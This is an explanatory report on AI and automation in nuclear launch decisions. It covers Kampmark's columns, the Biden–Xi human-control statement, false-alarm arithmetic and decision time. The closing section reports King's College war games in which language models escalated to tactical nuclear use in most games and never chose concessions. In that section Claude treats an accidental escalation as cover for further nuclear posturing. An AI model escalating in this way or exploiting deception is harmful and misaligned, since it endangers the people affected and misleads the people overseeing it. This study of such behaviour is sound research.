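# Binoy Kampmark on AI and automation in nuclear launch decisions

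## Who is Binoy Kampmark, and what has he written about machines in war?

Binoy Kampmark is an academic and columnist in Melbourne who writes on war, politics and technology. He was a Commonwealth Scholar at Selwyn College, Cambridge, and lectures at RMIT University, according to his Eurasia Review author page. He writes quickly and on a wide range of subjects. In nine days of June 2026, Eurasia Review ran at least five of his opinion pieces, on subjects including university rankings, the Iran–US memorandum of understanding and the Enhanced Games in Las Vegas. His work also appears in Middle East Monitor, On Line Opinion (an Australian journal of comment) and the Australian Independent Media Network.

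Nuclear-armed states are deciding how much to use artificial intelligence in the systems that detect an attack and help a leader choose a response. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A search found no columns by Kampmark since then on AI in nuclear warning or launch, although it did not cover every outlet's archive. Two columns on AI in the armed forces come closest. "Autonomous weapons and killer robots: new warnings, old habits" appeared in On Line Opinion on 8 September 2026, after a joint appeal by the United Nations and the Red Cross. "Perilous Surrender: The Pentagon Falls for Artificial Intelligence" appeared in Middle East Monitor on 5 October, after the Pentagon had added new chatbots to its internal AI portal.

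### The column of 8 September 2026

Kampmark (2026), in *Autonomous weapons and killer robots*, starts from an appeal that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), had just issued. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which they meant machines that target people on their own. They want states to ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict and those that attack people. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC explained that prediction matters because, while a weapon is on its way, a soldier may surrender or fall wounded and so gain legal protection, or civilians may walk into the area. He asked how anyone can limit a weapon if no one can foresee what it will do.

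Kampmark doesn't dispute any of this, but he complains that he has heard it before. The UN and the ICRC made a similar appeal in 2023 and asked for a binding treaty by 2026. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups campaigning for a ban, dates from October 2012. Kampmark finds its mission statement "fairly airy stuff" and thinks the campaign has made little headway recently.

Events have borne him out on the treaty. Overton (2026) noted in *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* in late November that thirteen years of UN talks had produced no binding rules. Days earlier, states had been due to meet in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty at all, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) explained in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. But the missing treaty is weak evidence against the campaigners, because the UN forum works by consensus and a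 single unwilling government can hold up the rest.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz also suggests that Guterres and Spoljaric Egger understate the danger. About two years ago, a swarm of ten drones came down on a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. Three civilians died in a similar way in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. If these accounts are right, armies have already crossed the red line.

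Kampmark's own thesis, which he turns to next, is that armed forces have let human control weaken. Human control is the requirement that a person, not a machine, decides whether to use a weapon. He says the sceptical officer who once weighed a target has been replaced by an "uncritical human consumer of data".

His main evidence is Lavender, an Israeli targeting system. Kampmark writes that the Israeli military used it in the first weeks of the Gaza war to generate 37,000 individual targets by crudely rating people on their ties to armed groups. He mentions two companion systems: The Gospel, which draws up target lists, and Where's Daddy?, which tracks where a listed person is before a strike. He takes the number from a +972 Magazine report that relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers and that the Israeli military disputed. Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026) later supported the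 general picture of hurried checking, writing in *AI: Seek and Destroy* that human oversight of Lavender and The Gospel often amounted to rubber-stamping that took seconds.

Kampmark reasonably infers that officers who approve machine-made lists at speed are deferring to the machine. His claim that they did so out of "laziness" is a guess, and he offers no evidence for it. He also links the scale of the killing directly to the software. But the killing also depended on commanders, who decided which of the 37,000 people listed to strike, with what weapon, and how much harm to bystanders to accept. His passage on Gaza does not separate those orders from the list. He attributes an "unshakeable" faith to the military establishment in general, but his evidence here is one army in one war and a contract dispute in Washington.

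Kampmark correctly calls Lavender a decision-support system, meaning software that sorts data, ranks threats or proposes options while a person formally decides. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover Lavender, because a human approved each target. Kampmark partly sees this further difficulty. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini centre their argument on this gap. They write that lawyers and ethicists have concentrated on weapons that fire by themselves, while decision-support systems can sideline human judgement and still leave human authority formally intact. Shortage of time, limited human attention and opaque software all contribute to this. One of their examples is nuclear early warning, where time is inherently short.

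### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Kampmark's other example is the dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude was the first model of its kind on the military's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to loosen its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, the Trump administration labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of federal contracts (Toh and Mullins 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*).

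The courts have not settled the matter. *Anthropic Beat the Pentagon in Court* (Isenberg, 2026) reports that US District Judge Rita Lin ruled the label unlawful on 27 August and called it retaliation against the company's speech. Kampmark cited a court finding in September. In October he fairly described the company's results in court as mixed, pointing to a report that an appeals court had let the Pentagon apply the label.

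Kampmark is less careful about what happened to the software. In *Perilous Surrender* (2026), he writes that the designation led to the removal of Anthropic's products from all national security systems. A month earlier, the Pentagon's technology chief had claimed only that 90% of the classified AI workload had left Anthropic, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. Toh and Mullins found that the military was still struggling in late October to remove Claude from critical systems.

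Kampmark presents the dispute as another case of military faith in machines, but it was about who sets the limits, and it is weak evidence of how much checking an officer does once the software is running. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued that a single company cannot hold the rules and policies of the US military in its hands. A government can take that view and still insist that officers make every decision to fire.

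Better evidence for his thesis came from US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East and used Claude during Operation Epic Fury through Palantir's Maven Smart System. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) take the operation as proof that AI is now central to American warfighting. The difficulty of removing Claude afterwards supports the same conclusion. Both facts show how quickly an armed force can come to depend on a tool, though not that its officers stopped thinking.

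The October column extends his criticism to the whole Defense Department. It is about GenAI.mil, a portal the Pentagon announced in December 2025 to bring commercial AI models to more than three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. Google's Gemini came first, followed by Grok and a military version of ChatGPT. Kampmark quotes a January memorandum in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" fighting force. He sees these developments as the start of "full-throated cognitive surrender", in which people give up their own reasoning to a machine.

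Most of the features Kampmark lists are those of office software. ChatGPT Mil keeps files and conversations together over long projects and searches documents with citations. Kampmark also reports that new Pentagon guidance on AI-assisted programming keeps humans fully accountable for the security and function of the code. Helping a logistics officer find a document is very different from helping a general determine whether missiles are coming. The column does establish Hegseth's ambition, since he asks in his memorandum for AI in every part of the force, "from front to back".

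### From the satellite to the president

Weak human control would do the most harm with nuclear weapons. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the order. Following a single warning through NC3 shows where software might be used.

In the United States, a warning begins with satellites that detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust. Some minutes later, ground radars look for the same missile as it rises above their horizon. Officers at a warning centre compare the satellite and radar data and judge whether the attack is real. This whole process is called early warning. If the officers take the alarm seriously, they bring senior commanders and the president into an emergency conference, where the president hears the assessment and the options for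 a strike. Only the president has launch authority, the power to order the use of nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to agree. After the president confirms his or her identity with a code, the order goes to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers.

The pressure in this chain comes largely from a posture called launch on warning, which lets a state retaliate after it detects an attack but before the warheads land. A president then need not wait and risk losing the land-based missiles in their silos, but may have to act on sensor data before any explosion has confirmed the attack.

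AI could be used at the first step, to distinguish missile launches from sunlight, fires and other sources of heat. It could report an attack that is not happening (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative), and tuning a system to avoid one kind of error tends to produce more of the other. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes a difficulty specific to neural networks, the type of software behind most current AI. They find patterns in data differently from the way people do, and it can be hard to work out how they reached a result or to get the same one twice. An officer who doubts the machine may lack the time and information to challenge it.

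When analysts put the evidence together at the next step, AI could combine radar tracks, satellite images and intelligence reports far faster than a human team. The European Leadership Network (2025) accepts that cautious use of AI here could improve a state's understanding of events, but it also finds grave risks, including unreliable output and exposure to cyberattack. Later, software could draft the president's briefing or rank the strike options. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, fear that such software would overwhelm the decision-maker with information at the worst possible moment.

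Much of the nuclear enterprise lies outside this chain, and AI is less troubling there. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists predictive maintenance, or spotting parts that are about to fail, among the likely benefits. Presenters at a Federation of American Scientists workshop worried less about output that people can check at leisure than about output meant to support a rapid decision, when nobody has time to validate it (FAS 2025). By that standard, a maintenance forecast is fairly safe, while a threat assessment during an attack is close to the worst case.

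The danger can also come from outside NC3. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) consider AI in conventional weapons as well, and its effect on second-strike credibility, a state's confidence that enough of its arsenal would survive an attack for it to retaliate. A government that loses that confidence has a reason to launch sooner, even if its own command system contains no AI.

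The uses in the warning chain described so far are all decision support. Under delegated launch, software would itself have the authority to order a strike, perhaps only under set conditions, such as the death of the leadership. An article in War on the Rocks takes this possibility seriously, at a time when the New START treaty has expired and China is on course for around 1,500 warheads by 2035. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives reasons to doubt that any state would delegate launch: nobody has data from real nuclear wars on which to train such a system, an enemy could try to fool it, and the use of nuclear weapons will always be a political decision. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, holds in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that authorising and carrying out a nuclear launch should remain the sole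 domain of human leaders.

A rule of that kind covers the launch order but not decision support, where the problem is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Stanley Center illustrates this with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when an early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Petrov correctly judged the alarm false. Another officer might well have trusted the system and reported a strike up the chain of command. Petrov had no launch authority, and his job was to pass on an assessment. If he had passed on the machine's, the Soviet leadership would still have had full control of the launch decision, but they would have been responding to an attack that did not exist.

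## What did Biden and Xi agree in 2024, and what does Kampmark make of it?

The first agreement between the United States and China on AI and nuclear weapons covers only the final decision to use the weapons. Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes the White House record, in which the presidents "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it prudently. A search found no column in which Kampmark assesses the statement, though many other writers have.

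### How the agreement came about

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended such a pledge in January 2021, in which the main nuclear powers would declare that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It also wanted the United States to discuss with Russia and China how AI might affect a crisis. Britain made its own pledge in June 2022 and a joint one with the United States and France two months later, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

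Meanwhile, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing were running a "Track II" dialogue, in which experts from both countries talk without committing their governments. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of this dialogue with laying the groundwork for the Lima agreement. Brookings has an interest in saying so, since it helped run the dialogue. The official talks went badly at first.

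Biden raised the subject with Xi in California in November 2023, and the two governments opened talks on AI. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported that experts thought the two sides could agree on nuclear command, since Chinese officials had shown some openness to it. But China rejected the American proposal when officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That September, 60 of the 100 countries at a summit in Seoul adopted a non-binding "blueprint for action" on military AI, which included a pledge on nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reported that China did not join them.

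The Pacific Research Institute's *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?*, a commentary hostile to Beijing, takes China's refusal in Geneva as a sign that the country had set out on an "exceedingly dangerous course". Rick Waters and Jeremy Chan of the consultancy Eurasia Group had offered a milder view before the talks, in GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. They thought China already accepted the norm. Zhang Jun, until recently its ambassador to the UN, had said in March 2024 that countries should keep weapon systems under human control at all times. Chan nonetheless expected Beijing to hesitate over an explicit statement because it disagreed with Washington about nuclear doctrine, including the American refusal to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Xi affirmed the principle in Lima six months after Geneva, even though Washington had not made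 that no-first-use promise, which supports Waters and Chan's view.

### What the statement covers

Biden and Xi's wording is narrower than the 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France, which covered "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Informing a decision includes most of the warning chain, and executing it includes sending the order to the crews. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision itself. If software judged a warning to be real, drafted the president's briefing and ranked the options, both governments could still say they had kept their word.

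The presidents also didn't define human control. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a human "in the loop" must select and authorise specific targets. A human "on the loop" can stop an automatic action but doesn't have to start it. Biden and Xi presumably meant "in the loop", the stricter arrangement. Even that settles only who has to approve a strike, not how much that person must know about the machine's advice or how long they must have to think about it.

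Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, point out that the statement is a political declaration, not a treaty, though they consider it an important signal. A later president can abandon it without breaking any law. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024) raised this worry within a week. It praised the achievement but warned that Donald Trump, about to return to office, was unpredictable in foreign policy.

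The two governments also set up no way to check on each other. Satellites helped to verify earlier arms control treaties by counting missile silos, but they cannot detect what software runs in a command centre. Inspectors could examine the software, but an engineer could change it after they left. Voluntary openness might partly make up for this, but Mennesson and Harjani find both states opaque about AI's role in their NC3.

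### Progress or a statement of the obvious?

Supporters of the statement can point out that the United States and China had never issued such a declaration together before, as heise online's *USA and China* noted. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called it a big victory for Biden after months of reported Chinese resistance to any talks on nuclear arms. Shanahan cites it as evidence of a growing international consensus. Other nuclear diplomacy has gone badly since. New START has no successor, and in 2026 the five-yearly review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) ended without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that governments may find more room for agreement on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field.

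The presidents, however, gave up nothing they wanted. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, more or less conceded this when he told reporters that the agreement did not come from any fear that either country was about to hand its weapons to AI. He called human control a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start (Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024)). New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* treats the statement as an easy one to agree on. AI Frontiers adds that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined than others to give up launch decisions. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the power to order a launch, and Xi holds that post.

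But some governments may have a use for automatic launch, which would make a promise to give it up more significant. Schwartz and Horowitz argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a leader would start a nuclear war, because it would be suicidal. If a machine will launch automatically, the leader can no longer back down, and the threat becomes easier to believe. A Royal Australian Air Force study guide sets out a similar argument alongside the dangers, which include malfunction, hacking and miscalculation, and notes that researchers want a ban. On this view, Biden and Xi ruled out something that could tempt a desperate government. However, only two governments made the promise, and neither is the most likely to be desperate.

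The sceptics' main complaint is that the statement addresses the wrong danger. Three weeks after the Lima meeting, Saltini and Pan (2024) argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that avoiding a "Skynet" scenario, named after the computer that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, does little to prevent launches that nobody intended. Petrov's false alarm could have led to such a launch. Kampmark makes a similar complaint about officers who accept a machine's data uncritically, though he is discussing conventional targeting, not the Lima statement.

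In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (July 2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association described several such dangers, none of which involves a machine deciding to launch a weapon. He warned of errors and hacking, and said an enemy could corrupt the data a language model learns from. The Pentagon also plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, so a cyberattack on conventional forces might look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal.

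Not everyone, however, wants to keep software out of the president's decision. New Paradigms Forum argues that a president with only a few minutes cannot examine many options, and that a decision-support tool might help compare their military effects and civilian harm more carefully than is possible today. A ban would also be hard to draft. According to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, early-warning systems already use semi-automated technologies to detect and track possible launches.

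These are good reasons not to ban AI from the warning chain, but they don't resolve Saltini and Pan's concerns. AI helps only when it works, so it needs testing and its users need some independent way to check its output, but Biden and Xi didn't agree on either.

### What governments have said since

Within weeks, the US Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that humans carry out a president's nuclear orders. The policy is in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. Other governments have used their own wording, and the main commitments that the Arms Control Association has collected differ in which part of the process they leave to people.

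| Date | Who made the commitment | What stays in human hands |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, in Lima | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| December 2024 | US Congress, in section 1638 | "Positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions |
| November 2025 | China, in a white paper on arms control | "Ultimate responsibility", and control of "all relevant weapons systems" |
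| May 2026 | Trump administration, in its report for the NPT conference | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| 2026 | Russia, in its report for the same conference | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement |

The Trump administration's report is the best evidence that the principle has lasted beyond Biden's presidency. It goes further than the Lima agreement and returns to the broader American promise of 2022. But "informing" is vague. It could mean that an officer checks every machine assessment against other data, or only that an officer reads it aloud. China's white paper gives a different reason for human control: to prevent unauthorised actions. That concern applies more to a weapon firing without orders than to software misleading a president.

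Russia accepts human control but rejects many of the terms others would use to define it. In December 2024, in comments on a UN General Assembly resolution about military AI, it opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. In its own comments, Pakistan urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse human control over nuclear use. The General Assembly followed in 2025 with a resolution specifically on AI in nuclear command, but such resolutions do not bind states. Russia's objection has some merit, since no one can show that a government has broken a rule whose terms are undefined, but the objection also suits a government that does not want the rule.

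In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met again in Shenzhen in November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that the two leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

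This understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons, but it may require less than the Lima agreement did, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Someone would also have to define a "major" action. The evidence for the understanding is a minister's account in a television interview, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, but the three leaders produced only general language on nuclear risks (EconoTimes, *Trump's Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal*, 2026).

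### Putting human control into practice

In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply or enforce the principle. In November, its magazine, *Arms Control Today*, published *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), which calls for cooperative security agreements that turn the broad principle into "operational safeguards".

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball wants the nuclear powers to make a formal and ideally binding commitment, and to hold technical talks on "firebreaks", barriers that keep a dangerous process from spreading. A binding text would be harder for a new president to abandon, but it would not solve the problem of verification.

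Experts in a US–China dialogue that informs official discussions have focused on what happens if an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and the affected government has minutes to decide whether its rival has attacked (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026)). They propose red lines around nuclear systems, human control over consequential cyberattacks, and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI (The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*). The hotline is the easiest of these to build, because neither government has to reveal its software to use it. Its value in a crisis would still depend on whether the caller believed the answer, since a government that had ordered an attack would also deny it.

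The United States could do some of the work alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a standard way for the Pentagon, US Strategic Command and the agency that maintains the warheads to assess AI before adding it to NC3. It would also give the Pentagon's research agency and its AI office seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council, so that officials consider AI's risks alongside decisions on modernising the arsenal. The timing matters because the United States is modernising NC3 now, and a component is easier to reject before engineers have built the rest of the system around it.

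The Asia Research Institute's *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn't* goes further and calls for international testing standards, national oversight committees and crisis communication channels, all under a comprehensive agreement among the major powers. States could begin their own testing without such an agreement. This would make a state's own warnings more trustworthy, but would reassure a rival only if the rival could see some of the results.

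## Could AI shorten decision time and start a nuclear war by accident?

A search found no column in which Kampmark discusses the speed of a nuclear decision or the risk of an accidental nuclear war, although On Line Opinion introduced his September column by asking whether the world had reached "Skynet 1.0". Other writers argue that AI could shorten decision time and that it could start a nuclear war by accident.

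Decision time is the time between when a leader receives a warning and the last moment they can order a response. Under launch on warning, a president has to decide before the warheads land. If AI shortens this time, whether directly or through the weapons and fears that come with it, the president has less chance to check the warning and is more likely to retaliate against an attack that isn't happening.

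Accidental escalation is movement towards nuclear use that no side intended. It can happen even when no one is rushed, for example if a system wrongly reports an attack or gives reckless advice, officers pass the output on, and the leader believes it.

### How many minutes does a president have?

An intercontinental missile takes less than 30 minutes to reach its target, according to *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, an article by Ross Andersen of *The Atlantic* that Reader Supported News reposted. A missile launched from a submarine near the enemy's coast can arrive in 15 minutes or less. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

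The table shows how the minutes might add up. The flight times are realistic, but the other figures are only illustrative.

| Step | Land-based missile | Land-based missile, faster analysis | Submarine missile, faster analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total flight time | 30 min | 30 min | 15 min |
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Officers compare satellite and radar data | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Aides get the president into the conference | 3 | 3 | 3 |
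| Crews receive and carry out the order | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Decision time** | **16** | **19** | **4** |

In this example, faster analysis gives the president three more minutes, far fewer than the fifteen lost to a closer launch. Software could not save all five minutes of assessment, because ground radars have to wait for the missile to rise above the horizon. Chatham House accepts that an AI model can recognise patterns faster than people can. It also reports concern that people who use such systems to select targets lack the time to assess the recommendations, so some of the minutes saved would be needed for checking them.

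New weapons are probably a bigger threat to decision time than software. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* argues that Russia's hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons have left people with less time to verify an alert and decide than at any point since the Cold War. Hypersonic gliders fly lower than ballistic missiles, so ground radars detect them later. Satellites can still detect the launch, so the president mainly loses time to confirm the first warning. An attack on the satellites could remove that warning too.

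AI does more to shorten decision time by making rivals fear for their nuclear forces. Kimball warns in a July paper for the Arms Control Association that AI could help a state track its enemy's nuclear forces on land, at sea and in the air, which would weaken the enemy's second-strike credibility. The enemy's leaders would feel that they had to act sooner, even though the missiles aimed at them would fly no faster. The strength of this effect depends on how good the tracking gets, and submarines remain hard to find.

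Lack of time can also be a reason to adopt AI. In 2019, Curtis McGiffin of the Air Force Institute of Technology and Adam Lowther, then at Louisiana Tech, argued that the shrinking window for a decision could leave the United States unable to retaliate. They proposed an AI that could make the launch decision itself. Andersen agrees with them about the window but rejects their solution. So does a submission to the UK Parliament, which holds that leaders need accurate information and the longest possible time to decide. A president willing to ride out an attack and retaliate with submarines would gain far more time than any software could provide.

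On balance, the evidence suggests that faster analysis directly adds a little decision time, but weapons and mistrust reduce it by more. AI contributes to the mistrust, but presidents had only minutes to decide long before modern AI existed.

### Petrov and the arithmetic of false alarms

Petrov's false alarm came from a much older kind of automation. The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018) recounts that on 26 September 1983 he was on duty as commander in a secret bunker outside Moscow, monitoring computers that sifted satellite data for signs of an American launch. The system reported one missile and then four more. Petrov doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and the ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as rocket exhaust.

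The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) would class such software as rule-based AI, which follows rules set by its developers. Early warning systems still use rule-based AI, which SIPRI (2024) calls predictable and transparent. Petrov's alarm shows that even predictable software can fail in conditions its developers did not foresee. Newer systems that learn from data could handle more varied conditions, but their errors are harder to explain.

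Even a very accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it sounds an alarm. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 1 in 10,000 checks coincides with a real attack. The detector catches 99.9% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other checks. Over 10 million checks, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the detector would catch 999 of them. It would also raise 9,999 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore:

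999 ÷ (999 + 9,999) ≈ 9%

An attack rate of one in 10,000 checks is far too high an estimate, since no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack. If there were one attack in every million checks, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. An officer who hears that the detector is "99.9% accurate" could easily conclude that nearly every alarm is real.

A second, independent sensor would make alarms much more reliable. Suppose it is just as accurate and officers treat an attack as real only if both sensors report it. The two would agree on about 998 of the 1,000 attacks and on only 10 false alarms, so a joint alarm would be real 99% of the time. However, requiring both sensors to agree would miss one more attack in every 1,000.

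That improvement depends on the sensors making different mistakes. Radar can help identify false alarms caused by sunlight on clouds because clouds do not affect it in the same way. If a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms also triggered the second, a joint alarm would be real only half the time. AI could create this problem if engineers trained both detectors on the same data or fed both streams into one model. Kimball quotes Shanahan's warning that combining data sources in this way "may create false confidence" in the picture leaders see. An officer who simply accepts the machine's assessment also adds no independent check.

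Confirmation takes time, though. If the radar cannot yet detect the missile and the president has four minutes left, the choice may rest on the satellite alone. In the example, an alarm from the satellite alone is 9% likely to be real, compared with 99% once the radar confirms it. Short decision time is therefore most dangerous when it forces a leader to act before data from the second sensor arrives.

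Better software could also reduce the danger. The Arms Control Association's *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* describes significant benefits from using machine learning to sort large amounts of sensor data and give leaders accurate, timely information. It suggests that such systems could help the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) assess increasingly complex warning data. In one example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise the chance that a single alarm is real from 9% to 50%.

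Engineers can test part of this in peacetime because they have decades of data from days without an attack. They have no data from a real nuclear attack and little from a severe crisis in which an enemy is jamming or spoofing the sensors, so a low false-alarm rate in normal conditions might not hold in such a crisis.

Petrov considered what an American president would plausibly do as well as what the computer reported, which partly supports AI Frontiers' view that nuclear use is always a political matter. But he had reason to doubt the alarm, and a false alarm of 200 missiles during a real crisis would have looked much more believable.

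### What happened when language models fought a nuclear crisis?

A language model that advises a leader could go wrong in different ways from a detector, which only has to identify whether an attack is under way. The best-known evidence comes from war games at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, in 21 games over 329 turns.

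On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

Accounts of the study disagree about what happened in 95% of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the figure to signalling in its headline, but later quotes Payne applying it to tactical nuclear use. The paper contains both figures. At least one side used nuclear signalling, such as alerts or posturing, in every game, and both sides did so in 20 of the 21 games (95%). At least one side crossed the threshold for tactical use in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Individual models crossed it less often, with Claude doing so in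 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

The figure for tactical use is probably an upper limit. Payne counts any action that scores 450 (a limited nuclear strike) or more on a hidden scale. But the options at 850 and 950 are threats to attack cities, so a game in which a player jumped straight to one of them would count as nuclear use even if nobody had fired a weapon.

The models never chose the eight options that involved a concession. Their mildest action, returning their forces to their starting positions, made up 6.9% of all choices. Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back down. Payne (2026) writes in *Shall we play a game?* that opponents backed down 25% of the time after tactical nuclear use, but in the paper that figure covers all nuclear-level actions, including signalling. For tactical use, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% in another.

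Payne also built accidents into the game. An action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of escalating by one to three steps, and only the player who took it knew the escalation was unintended. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, an accident had pushed it beyond the action it chose. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. Because Payne set the odds, the games can't show how often real accidents would happen, but they do show how a player might exploit one. In some games, Claude reasoned that its opponent would mistake an accident for deliberate strategy, which would give Claude cover for further nuclear posturing.

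GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The deadline limited the number of turns, but the model had as much time to think on each one. The deadline scenarios also had higher stakes. One of them told players that whoever struck first would probably survive, and Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. The result is better evidence of how a player behaves when it is about to lose its last chance to act, as a president might be with missiles still in their silos, than of how it behaves when it has little time to decide.

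Claude was more careful in the opening turn of one first-strike game, where it raised doubts similar to those Petrov had about his alarm. It wrote that its intelligence reports had significant gaps and that acting on a false one could trigger the exchange it was trying to prevent.

### Why did the models escalate?

The game's rules rewarded aggression. Territory moved towards whichever side chose the more aggressive action, with larger gaps between the two choices moving more territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Several scenarios also included warnings that weakness would lose a player its allies or its government. Payne had no human players for comparison, but he cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

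Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, say that treating such experiments as ordinary war games is a category error. War games exist to study human judgement, so a game between language models reveals something about the models but little about how people would behave. Payne largely agrees, since he presents his work as a study of "machine psychology", so the criticism applies more to the headlines about it than to his paper.

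Panda and Reddie also call it plausible that the escalation comes from the texts models are trained on, though they don't claim to have tested this. The classic books on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, and much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war after limited use. Governments publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts would therefore learn the threats but not the doubts.

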